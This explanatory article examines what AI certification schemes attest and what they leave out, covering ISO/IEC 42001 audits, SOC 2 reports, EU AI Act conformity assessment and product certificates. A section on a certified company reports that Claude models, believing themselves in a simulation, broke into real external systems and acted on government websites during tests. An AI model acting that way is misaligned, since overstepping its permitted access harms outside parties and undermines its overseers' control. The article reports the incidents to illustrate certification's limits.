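# Third-party certification of AI components: what certificates of trustworthiness can and cannot guarantee

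## What it means to certify an AI component

In certification, an independent body assesses a named thing against stated criteria and issues a certificate if the thing meets them. Makers of electrical goods have long relied on certification, and since about 2018 governments, professional associations and companies have proposed or started schemes for artificial intelligence. One version of the idea is to certify components, which are parts of an AI system that a supplier can deliver separately, such as a pre-trained model, a dataset, a filter, a software library or a cloud service. Buyers of a certified component might not have to examine it themselves.

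A firm might build a tool for screening job applications, which an employer will use to decide whom to interview. It buys a language model from one supplier, a document reader that turns CVs into structured fields from another, and a safety filter that blocks abusive or improper output from a third. Before selling the tool, the firm must decide how much it needs to know about the parts it bought. It can test them itself, which takes time and may require access that the suppliers refuse, or it can accept a certificate from each supplier and test only what it has added.

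The firm is invented, but its situation is common. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) puts the number of commercial AI tools for hiring at more than 250 and describes screening systems as assemblies of parsers, ranking algorithms and scoring models from different vendors. AI supply chains like this extend well beyond hiring. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to reconstruct a network of about 9,700 organisations linked by supply, investment, partnership and similar ties. The search started from 36 large model developers and did not cover private deals, so the map is most detailed around the big laboratories and probably sparse where small integrators buy from small suppliers.

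### Who takes part

The firm in the example is the integrator, the developer that builds a system from components, some of them from other organisations. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system. A company that builds a screening tool for its own hiring is both integrator and deployer.

An integrator may never deal with the organisations behind a certificate. A scheme owner writes and maintains the certification scheme, the rules that set what assessors examine, which criteria and methods they use, and how long the result is valid. A certification body assesses the component and issues the certificate. An accreditation body assesses the certification body and, through accreditation, formally recognises it as competent and impartial.

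Different kinds of organization can fill these roles. Under the definitions in *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a scheme owner can be a public authority, a trade association or the certification body itself, and an accreditation body may derive its authority from market acceptance alone. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises buyers that a certification body without it may still be reputable. ISO writes many of the standards but does not certify anyone. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes the assessor, who carries out the examination, from the certifier, who issues the certificate. For example, a government agency might certify an AI system based on a consulting firm's examination.

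Suppose the supplier of the safety filter applies for a certificate. The certification body selects what to examine, then tests, inspects or audits it. It reviews the findings, decides whether they show that the filter meets the requirements, and issues its statement. Later it may repeat some of this work, a step ISO calls surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the filter fails to meet the requirements.

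The target of certification is the exact thing, version and configuration that the certificate covers. The conditions of use are the inputs, settings and surroundings under which the assessors showed the property to hold. For the filter, the target might be one numbered release, and the conditions might be English text and the default threshold. An integrator who runs French CVs through it is outside the conditions of use, even though the certificate is still valid. In a composite evaluation, an assessor later examines the whole screening tool and reuses the filter's certified results instead of repeating the tests.

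### Declarations, audits, reports and labels

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets its requirements, and ISO classifies it by who does the work. When a supplier tests its own model and vouches for the result, the assessment is first-party and the statement is called a declaration. When an integrator tests a model it has bought, the assessment is second-party, because the integrator has a user's interest in the outcome. Only a body that is independent of the supplier and has no such interest can certify the model. An outside consultant who works under the supplier's control still counts as the first party, so an "external review" advertised by a supplier may be a first-party assessment. "Self-certification" is, in ISO's terms, a declaration. Cihon and colleagues see a conflict of interest in it, which audits and liability rules can sometimes reduce.

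An audit is an activity in which auditors gather information and judge how far something meets a set of requirements. It may lead to a certificate, or to an internal memorandum that no customer sees.

Attestation reports are harder to classify. Cloud providers often show their customers a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant examines the provider's controls over client data and gives an opinion on whether they work. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the American accountants' institute AICPA, insists in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that this is not a certification. The distinction seems slight under ISO's broad definition, which counts almost any third-party attestation as certification, but her practical point is a good one. The examination can cover any combination of five areas (security, confidentiality, privacy,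 processing integrity, availability), so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have had quite different things examined. Giving both the same badge would mislead customers, who have to read the report to see what it covers.

A label, by contrast, requires almost no reading. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) describe the trust mark as a seal that consumers without technical knowledge can understand, though they doubt that consumers will believe a marked product behaves better than an unmarked one. A label may be based on a full certificate or only on the supplier's word, and nobody can tell which from the seal alone.

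### Four objects of certification

An independent body can certify an organisation, a development process, a product or a person. Components count as products, and *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists them explicitly alongside whole systems. Suppose the language model's supplier sends the integrator four genuine certificates.

One kind of certificate, the management-system certificate, certifies that a company's processes meet a standard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it attests to a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same distinction for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

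A certificate can also cover how the supplier developed the model, including how it documented the training data and what it tested before release. Customers cannot observe these things in the finished product. Cihon and colleagues call them Potemkin attributes, and distinguish them from credence attributes such as bias, which outsiders can detect, but only over many observations or at great cost. Certification is useful for both kinds because a single buyer is badly placed to check either. Yet none of the seven AI certification programmes and proposals that Cihon and colleagues reviewed in 2021 certified the management of a process.

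The integrator was hoping for a certificate for the model itself, and some schemes do certify AI products. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) gives CertX as an example of direct certification of AI applications. Malta's government opened a scheme in 2020 that certifies a system for one particular use, but nobody had applied to it when Cihon and colleagues wrote.

The last kind of certificate is for a person, such as the supplier's chief engineer. These certificates vary widely. Finland's public course *Elements of AI*, which is meant for civic education rather than professional training, gives one to anyone who completes 90% of the exercises and scores at least half marks on those attempted. But Cihon and colleagues give certificates for individuals in general a low rating, partly because methods in fairness and safety change so fast that proof of knowing them soon becomes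 outdated.

An integrator who confuses a certificate for a company with a certificate for its model will draw conclusions that the assessors never reached. The company's certificate shows that the supplier has a procedure for handling complaints about bias, but not whether the model ranks women's CVs lower than men's. The mistake is easy to make because a well-run company is some evidence of a good product. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement on quality-management certificates by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (whose role has since passed to another body), tells customers to expect an organisation that consistently provides conforming products. It also warns that the certificate does not ensure that every product conforms, or imply that the product itself is certified. The inference fails in the opposite direction too, because a certificate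 for one version of the model is no evidence that the supplier will handle the next version with care.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Certification should aim at trustworthiness rather than directly at trust, although its advocates often promise that it will build trust in AI. Trustworthiness is a property of the thing or person that others rely on. CSIRO defines it for an AI system as the ability to adhere to laws, regulations and ethics principles. Trust is the estimate of trustworthiness made by those who do the relying, and that estimate can easily be wrong. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, recalls the professional investors who entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused a measles vaccine that was far safer than the disease.

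O'Neill concludes that an audit is worthwhile only if it reveals trustworthiness and untrustworthiness, so that people can give or refuse their trust with reason. This gives two separate tests for any system of accountability, which are whether it leads to more trustworthy performance and whether it gives the people who must decide evidence they can use. A scheme can pass one and fail the other. If the filter's evaluation report is accurate but the integrator's staff cannot interpret it, the evaluation may have improved the filter without helping them decide. Simplification has its own drawback, as O'Neill shows with school league tables, which parents can read only because the compilers assumed that exam marks in all subjects are equivalent.

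Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways a certificate can misinform. It may be false because the component does not meet the criteria, or it may be true but irrelevant because meeting the criteria does not achieve what the scheme's designers wanted. For example, a filter might meet its criteria by blocking every word on a prescribed list of slurs, but still let through a politely worded recommendation to reject older applicants.

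Accreditation is meant to guard against bad certifiers, but it raises the same question about who checks the accreditation body. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, one of her Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) held that this regress has no complete answer. In her view, "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust", but every safeguard leaves something uncovered, and people have to rely on trust for the rest.

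Machine learning researchers also use "certificate" for some mathematical proofs about a model, such as a proof that no change to an input below a stated size can alter the output. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) counts the search for such theoretical guarantees as part of research on robustness, meaning whether a model behaves as expected under unusual or hostile conditions. From here on, "mathematical certificate" means a proof of this kind, and "certificate" alone means the statement of an independent body.

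### Many hands and the accountability gap

In 1996, long before firms built products from pre-trained models, Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, described software's problem of "many hands": so many people contribute to a system that when it does harm, no one answers for the whole. Cooper and colleagues set out the four levels she identified. Inside a company, no single person is responsible for all the decisions. Different groups write different modules, and some modules come from outside. The finished software depends on other software, which may itself be unreliable. Hardware can also fail in ways that look like faults in the code. Machine learning makes the problem recursive, because a pre-trained model is already the work of many people when the integrator buys it.

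Cooper and colleagues take their definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a journalist, when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to that forum and may face sanctions. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can make any party explain, correct or pay for it.

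In the screening example, suppose the tool rejects qualified applicants with foreign degrees more often than other qualified applicants. An explanation is hard to get because each party sees only its own segment. The employer cannot inspect the model, and the model's supplier does not know how the integrator set the cut-off score. Correction may stall even after someone finds the cause. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the legal duty to act and the technical means to do so often lie with different parties, who have no obligation to coordinate. As for payment, Nissenbaum was already complaining in 1996 about software companies that used their licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what they owned and sold.

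Sharma and Molamohammadi show how a gap can arise but not how common it is, because they reviewed literature and legislation and did not follow a real tool through its suppliers. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm back to a pre-trained component as a technical challenge that people can address. The problem is worse when the organisation the law holds responsible doesn't know of the risks that others have built into the system, which *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes may happen. The paper proposes keeping that organisation primarily responsible, while regulators also consider what the others contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

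A certificate could narrow the accountability gap by recording which version of a component an identifiable body examined and what it found, so that people investigating a failure have someone to question. It could also widen the gap, because it adds the certification body to the parties that share responsibility. A certificate's assurance is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, as ISO's vocabulary makes explicit.

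### Where the views part

There are three competing positions on how to use certification. Some people want independent bodies to certify components, so that integrators can rely on the result instead of evaluating each part again. Others would certify only whole systems, in the setting where a deployer uses them. A third group thinks responsibility should stay with those who build and deploy systems, whatever certificates their suppliers have. The three groups disagree on five points: whether certified properties still hold when an integrator combines the parts; whether a result still holds after the component or its surroundings have changed; whether certification bodies are honest and competent enough to rely on; what developers, buyers and users do once they have a certificate; and who is legally responsible when a certified component fails.

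## What today's standards and certificates attest

How far an integrator can rely on a supplier's certificate depends first on its wording. In October 2025, the certification body A-LIGN (2025) issued a certificate to Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work. The certificate confirms that "the organization has a Management System according to ISO/IEC 42001". Its scope includes the company's own models and "third party LLMs", which are language models it obtains through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A-LIGN examined how Automation Anywhere manages its use of these third-party models, but a buyer who reads the certificate quickly could think it had examined the models themselves.

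### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes with which an organisation provides, develops or uses AI. Clauses 4 to 10 contain these requirements, which cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex lists reference controls, and the organisation records in a statement of applicability which of them it applies and why it has left others out. A-LIGN's certificate cites this statement by its initials, and a buyer can ask for it to see which controls the organisation claims to have.

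The scope can list particular services. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate that covers four, including Textract, which extracts text from documents. An integrator could use Textract to read CVs in a screening tool. The integrator would learn from the certificate that Amazon runs Textract under an audited management system, but not how often Textract misreads a CV.

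When Amazon obtained that certificate, there was no standard specifically for auditors of AI management systems. They worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all kinds of management systems. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this is a new certification market. Buyers have less assurance that the auditors behind earlier certificates knew much about machine learning, though this alone does not make those certificates unsound.

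The additions in the final draft of the standard, dated January 2025 (ISO, 2025), require the certifier to define the knowledge its team needs for the client's technical area, such as image recognition in healthcare, although no single auditor has to have all of it. The certifier may not advise a certification client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". An annex sets out how to calculate the length of an audit based on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with factors for adjustment. Before adjustment, a small company with a powerful model could therefore have a shorter audit than a large company with a trivial one.

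### One audit from application to renewal

The research paper *CEDAR-42001* describes a method for getting more information out of ISO/IEC 42001 audits and tries it on an invented company, Meridian Robotics, which builds and operates mobile robots. The method's developers wrote Meridian's policies, registers and records, and deliberately put contradictions in them. The case is useful for following an audit through, but no certification body took part, so this section goes through the usual steps of an audit using Meridian's file.

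The company first applies and proposes a scope. The certifier reviews the application, chooses a team with suitable knowledge and works out how long the audit should take. Meridian's scope leaves out the communication network that carries commands and stop messages to its robots. An auditor can object to an exclusion like this. If it stands, the certificate will not cover the network, and a customer can discover this only by reading the scope closely.

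In the first stage of the audit itself, the auditors review the company's AI policy, register of AI assets, risk assessment, risk treatment plan and statement of applicability, and decide whether the company is ready for the second stage.

The second stage usually takes place at least partly on site. The auditors interview staff and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. Meridian would have trouble here. Its statement of applicability records some controls as implemented, but its files contain no evidence that anyone operates them. Nobody monitors how well the models perform in service. The company also bought its perception model, the part that interprets sensor data, from a supplier and has not finished checking it. The audit covers this model only by checking whether Meridian manages the supplier properly, and the auditors do not run the model on test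 images.

The auditors then record any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. The researchers split the standard into 159 requirements and found that Meridian met 143 of them, with eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one opportunity for improvement. Under their rules, a nonconformity is major if, for example, it is systemic or concerns something critical to safety. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to verify that a company has corrected its major nonconformities before issuing a certificate, so Meridian would have to fix seven problems first. For minor nonconformities, the certifier can accept a plan to correct them. Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

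Salesforce's ISO 42001 certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a renewal audit at the end, according to the company's page *ISO 42001:2023*. The surveillance audits are shorter than the first audit and sample only parts of the system. AWS had its first surveillance audit in November 2025 and reported no findings. The certifier can order a special audit between the yearly ones, and it can suspend or withdraw a certificate or narrow its scope.

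### What the auditors ask

Each of the 159 questions in *CEDAR-42001* covers one obligation that an auditor can assess separately. When the researchers sorted Meridian's answers by part of the robot operation, 127 fell under governance, which covers who is responsible, which records exist and how management reviews them. The other 32 concerned a particular layer of the system, such as sensing, communication or control, but these questions are also about practices. The standard sets no technical security level for components and no maximum error rate for models.

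A company can also meet a requirement without doing much about it afterwards. The researchers scored every practice from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including whether the company monitors the practice, improves it and coordinates it across the parts of the system. They called assurance "high" if the average for those three was at least 2.5. Of the 143 requirements met by Meridian, a fictional company, 49 (34.3%) reached that level. Other definitions of "high" gave shares between 22.4% and 46.2%. In the sensing and perception layer, the average monitoring score was 0.8. Because Meridian is fictional, these figures don't indicate how real certified companies perform, and a single analyst derived the list of questions. The case shows, however, that a company could pass every question with only weak evidence about what happens after deployment.

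The researchers also applied their questions to a real accident. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped after another vehicle had thrown a pedestrian into its path, then pulled over with the pedestrian still underneath. From the public record, the researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. One was a major nonconformity under the clause on operational control, for the decision to pull over. But they knew about that manoeuvre only because investigators had already described it. An auditor applying the same clause before the crash would have asked whether Cruise planned and controlled its operations, but the clause does not call for simulating a pedestrian under the car.

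### A certified company whose models misbehaved

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited certification body. The announcement gives no expiry date, but with the usual three-year term the certificate would run until about the start of 2028. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists the certification in an entry dated 21 October 2025, which was still there about a year later.

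*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. On 9 October it reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

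None of this shows that Schellman was wrong to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to look for risks, treat them, and take corrective action when something goes wrong. Publishing an investigation and cutting off internet access are both corrective actions. The standard does not require that a model stay within its instructions. At the next surveillance visit, an auditor might still ask how the misconfiguration arose and why nobody noticed it sooner, and might record a nonconformity depending on the answers.

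At least one of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, did not exist when Schellman issued the certificate. A management-system certificate can remain valid across new models because it does not depend on how any one model behaves. This makes it practical for a company that releases models every few months, but it also means that an integrator building on Claude cannot infer from the certificate how a given version will behave with access to a live network.

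Companies do not always make this clear. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes accredited certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks", which is close to what the certificate attests. Salesforce goes further in an announcement headed "It's a big deal for Agentforce customers", which presents the certificate as an achievement for Agentforce, its line of AI agents, and says that independent auditors have validated its AI. A customer could conclude that somebody had tested the agents. The announcement also calls the result an "accreditation", which is what a certification body obtains, not its client.

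### SOC 2 reports

Suppliers often list a SOC 2 report alongside an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as Anthropic does for its commercial products. For a Type I SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a company's controls at one point in time. For a Type II report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to twelve months according to Claude Implementation's *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, an unofficial guide. Customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read a SOC 2 report.

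A SOC 2 report covers a past period. Unlike a certificate, it has no expiry date, but customers can rely on it less the longer ago that period ended. For the hiring tool, the report might show that the language model's supplier restricted access to client data during that period. This is useful to an integrator about to send thousands of CVs through the supplier's servers, but it doesn't show how the model ranks them.

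### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

These certificates are voluntary, but the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires conformity assessment for systems it classifies as high-risk. There are two groups of high-risk systems. The first covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education and employment, and includes the CV-screening tool. The second covers AI systems in products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

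Under Article 43, the provider alone carries out the assessment for employment and almost everything else in Annex III. In this procedure, called internal control, it checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The law therefore requires no outside body to look at the screening tool. The exception is biometric systems, whose providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has recognised for the purpose, or common specifications, which the Commission itself issues. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, a certifier that national authorities have designated for this work.

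For products under Annex I, the assessment follows the product's own law. An AI system in this group counts as high-risk only if that law requires third-party assessment of the product, but this does not guarantee that an outsider will examine it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that where the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer keeps that choice even if the product contains high-risk AI.

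Under Article 44 of the Act as adopted in 2024, certificates from notified bodies are valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the notified body can extend them after a reassessment. Internal control produces no certificate and has no fixed term, but the provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

The assessment always covers a system with an intended purpose. A language model or dataset that a supplier sells to the integrator gets no separate certificate under this procedure, though component suppliers have some duties to help the integrator comply. The Act does use the term "safety component", which the 2026 amendment defines as a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A filter that stops a hiring tool from producing insults is probably not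 a safety component, even if its supplier calls it one.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (the law firm Cuatrecasas gives the same dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on sale before the relevant date get a grace period. If the integrator sells its first copy of the screening tool in 2026, it can generally keep selling the same design after December 2027 without a conformity assessment, until it makes a significant change. An employer that buys such a tool in 2028 may therefore find that it has not been assessed under the Act.

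The European Union gave the delay in standards as one reason for the new dates. A provider that follows harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity under Article 40, meaning authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements those standards cover. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they agreed to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several might not arrive until April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting interim guidance in case they were late. An April release would leave providers of Annex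 III systems about eight months before their new date.

One standard, EN 18286, is further along. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) records its adoption on 12 July 2026. Adoption alone does not create the presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews a standard against the Act and then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Even after that publication, EN 18286 would help more to show how a provider works than how accurate its system is, because it covers the provider's quality management system.

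An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers organisational governance, not the technical evidence that Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act require on matters such as training data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction, though it calls the certificate the strongest available signal of due diligence.

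### Self-certifying an emotion recogniser

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried to produce technical evidence of this sort for a real system, the software behind an art installation in which a webcam reads a viewer's face and a film changes with the viewer's emotions. They took their criteria from the AI assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, a long questionnaire that covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They assessed two, reliability and fairness. Other dimensions also carried medium risk in this application, but the researchers ran out of time to assess them.

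Researchers rebuilt the original software because nobody was maintaining it. The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions and was right 53.88% of the time. But its confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from a blind guess, so it rated the four emotions almost equally likely. The accuracy figures in the documentation didn't show this. The researchers found it only by testing the model, and an auditor who reviewed only the documents would have missed it.

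They then enlarged the network, changed the training method and added images. They also labelled the faces by apparent gender, race and age, because they could not measure fairness without those labels. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above their 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so the gain is only approximate. The confidence figure is also less reassuring than the researchers suggest, because if it is an average over the test images, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

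In the fairness assessment, the model's accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men and by up to 7.85 points between racial groups, which the researchers considered acceptable. Accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61%. The researchers accepted this because elderly people were not the installation's main audience, but noted that other uses would require a solution first. The same model could therefore satisfy the catalogue in a gallery but not in a care home.

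Autischer and colleagues concluded that their system met the catalogue's criteria for the two dimensions, but that this did not amount to legal conformity. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. They also had not carried out the Act's procedure, which requires a quality management system, prescribed documentation, a plan for monitoring the system in use and a formal declaration. The Act treats emotion recognition as biometric, so without harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, a commercial provider could not certify itself and would need a notified body. The catalogue worked well as a development tool, since it led the researchers to a fault they would otherwise have left in place.

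### Certificates for AI products

Some schemes offer an independent assessment of the system itself. One is TRUSTED AI, which comes from the testing and certification company TÜV Austria, working with a software research centre and the University of Linz. According to a company press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), assessors examine robustness, reliability, secure software development and data protection, and check whether the system is good enough for a defined area of use. Clients can start with a gap analysis, move to technical inspections and end with a certificate from TÜV Austria. According to the release, the partners have used the method in numerous projects, but it includes no results and no period of validity.

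In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a scheme they developed with the certification company CertX. They drew 139 objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, and set out 260 methods for showing that a system meets them. Some methods concern the developer's processes or records, and others are technical methods applied to the model. The applicant makes the initial assessment of the system's risk, and the certifier checks it.

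To meet one objective, the applicant chooses suitable performance metrics, states the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. The applicant can therefore set its own targets, so an integrator would need to see those figures as well as the certificate. The scheme has 62 objectives for human oversight but only two for safety. It had none for fairness when Forster and colleagues wrote, although they planned to add it, so a certificate under that version could not have shown the firm whether its hiring tool treated women and men alike.

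Other schemes certify different things. Forster and colleagues describe CertifAIEd, the certification programme of the engineers' professional association IEEE, as assessing the transparency, accountability, bias and privacy of AI-related processes. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Certifiers can also combine levels of certification, since ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product scheme to use a supplier's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice.

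| Instrument | Object | Evidence examined | Validity | What an integrator may infer about a component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Three years, with annual surveillance | If the scope names it, the supplier manages it under audited procedures. Its measured behaviour remains unknown. |
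| SOC 2 Type II report | A service provider's controls in selected areas | An accountant's tests of those controls | No expiry date; covers a past period | The supplier's controls worked as the report describes during that period. |
| AI Act, internal control | A high-risk system with an intended purpose | The provider's own review of its quality system and technical documentation | No fixed term; repeated after substantial modification | The provider declares that the whole system conforms. No outsider has checked. |
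| AI Act, notified body | A biometric system, or AI in some regulated products | The quality system and technical documentation, with further tests where needed | Up to four years (Annex III) or five (Annex I) | An outside body has assessed the whole system for its stated purpose, and the component only as part of it. |
| TRUSTED AI certificate | An AI system for a defined use | Technical inspection, development practices and data protection | No period given in the 2026 press release | If the component is itself the certified system, it met the criteria for that use. |
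| Fraunhofer catalogue, used for self-assessment | An AI application | The developer's own tests and documents | None; applies to the version tested | The developer has looked for certain faults and reports what it found. |

None of these results passes automatically from a supplier to its customer. The software company Unless runs on Amazon's infrastructure and lists Amazon's information-security certificates on its website, but its *Company policies* adds that the company "is not automatically certified by association".

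## The case for certifying components so that developers can rely on them

Integrators can learn little from most current certificates about how a purchased component behaves. Supporters of component certification want an independent body to examine each component's behavior thoroughly once and publish the results in a form that every customer can use.

Suppose 200 firms build products on the same language model. Without a certificate, each has to find out for itself how often the model invents facts or ranks women's CVs lower than men's. If each spends $5,000, together they spend $1 million on 200 shallow assessments that largely repeat one another. If they shared one thorough assessment costing $500,000 instead, each firm would save $2,500, which it could spend on testing what is specific to its own product.

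Those sums are invented, but thorough assessments are expensive. SAP's *Assert4Soa Advanced Security Service Certificates for SOA* (2012) put the price of a fairly demanding security evaluation, at level 4 of the international Common Criteria scheme, at $300,000 to $750,000, and the time at one to two years. A start-up with ten employees could not pay that much, but it could pay a two-hundredth of it, or $1,500 to $3,750.

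Small firms lack access to suppliers' evidence as well as money. A supplier might open its training data and model weights to a single assessor bound by confidentiality, but it is unlikely to open them to 200 customers, some of whom may be competitors. A shared assessment could therefore contain evidence that no integrator could get even if it paid. The drawback is that if the assessor overlooks a fault, all 200 products may have it, whereas 200 separate assessments, however shallow, would give 200 chances to notice it.

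### A shared tool in drug trials

American drug regulation already works this way for research tools. According to *Drug Development Tool Qualification Programs*, once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has qualified a tool for a stated context of use, any company can use it for that purpose, and the agency generally does not reconsider its suitability. In December 2025, the FDA qualified its first AI tool, AIM-NASH, which scores images of liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a severe fatty liver disease (FDA, 2025). Several experts usually score each biopsy independently, which is slow, and their scores vary. In the validation studies, scores produced with the tool's help agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists' scores did.

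Under FDA's *Qualification Process for Drug Development Tools*, a drug company can rely on the qualification only if it follows the specified procedures and uses the tool for the qualified purpose, and if no new information conflicts with the basis for the decision. A pathologist also reviews every slide and accepts or rejects the score.

Supporters of component certification see this as close to ideal, because many users can rely on one examination of the tool for a stated use. But the FDA is unusual in that it both qualifies the tool and later judges the trials in which companies use it, so a drug company knows that the authority it has to convince already accepts the tool. An integrator who relies on a private body's certificate for a language model has no assurance that a court or regulator will accept the certificate.

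### The market for lemons

Supporters also argue that without certificates, good components may disappear from the market. The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which explains why sellers of good used cars have trouble getting a fair price. Sellers know whether a car is a lemon, meaning a bad one, but buyers do not. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average car, owners of good cars refuse it, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

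The same could happen with safety filters. Suppose half the filters on sale are good, and each is worth $100 a month to an integrator and costs its supplier $80 to provide. The other half are weak, and each is worth $40 and costs $30. An integrator who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. At that price the suppliers of good filters lose money and leave. Integrators then realise that only weak filters remain and will pay no more than $40. Nobody buys a good filter, although both sides would have gained from a sale at $90.

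If a certification body passes only the good filters, they can sell for up to $100 again, which leaves up to $20 a month to pay for the certificate. The body can pass some weak filters and still keep the good ones on the market. Suppose it passes every good filter and a fraction *q* of the weak ones. A certified filter is then worth (100 + 40*q*) / (1 + *q*) dollars on average. In this example, even if the certificate is free, that covers the $80 a good filter costs only when *q* is no more than one half.

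Akerlof mentioned guarantees, brand names and professional licences as other ways to reassure buyers. For AI, Cihon and colleagues distinguish the "selection problem" of finding a good supplier from the "monitoring problem" of checking that it keeps its promises. A certificate can help with both only if it is accurate. They recommend repeated assessment by qualified independent assessors, who should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Applicants that fail should lose a good deal of reputation or sales, but the assessment should not be so burdensome that good suppliers stay away.

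Cihon and colleagues cite research on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, as evidence that certificates can work. Companies with the certificate are more likely to have the practices it requires, and companies with those practices have better environmental results. This may be because better companies apply more often, but the certificate would still help an integrator identify good suppliers, even if it didn't make them good. A more serious limitation is that ISO 14001 certifies management systems, so the research provides little evidence about certificates for a product as hard to test as a language model.

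### Certificates that software can read

The technical side of the proposal began with web services, which are programs that other programs call over the internet. By about 2010, an application could choose and replace services while it was running, so a certificate for the whole application would be out of date after the first replacement. According to the project's record on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, existing schemes gave users no reliable way to judge an application made of several services in the place and at the time it would run.

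ASSERT4SOA, an EU-funded project with SAP among its partners, set out to certify the services instead and to make the certificates machine-readable. A third party would test a service and link each certified property to the evidence for it. An application could specify, for example, that it needed a document reader that encrypts CVs. Software would compare this requirement with the certificates of the available readers and choose a reader that met it. In its slogan, the project asked why people who live in certified houses and drive certified cars would use an uncertified service.

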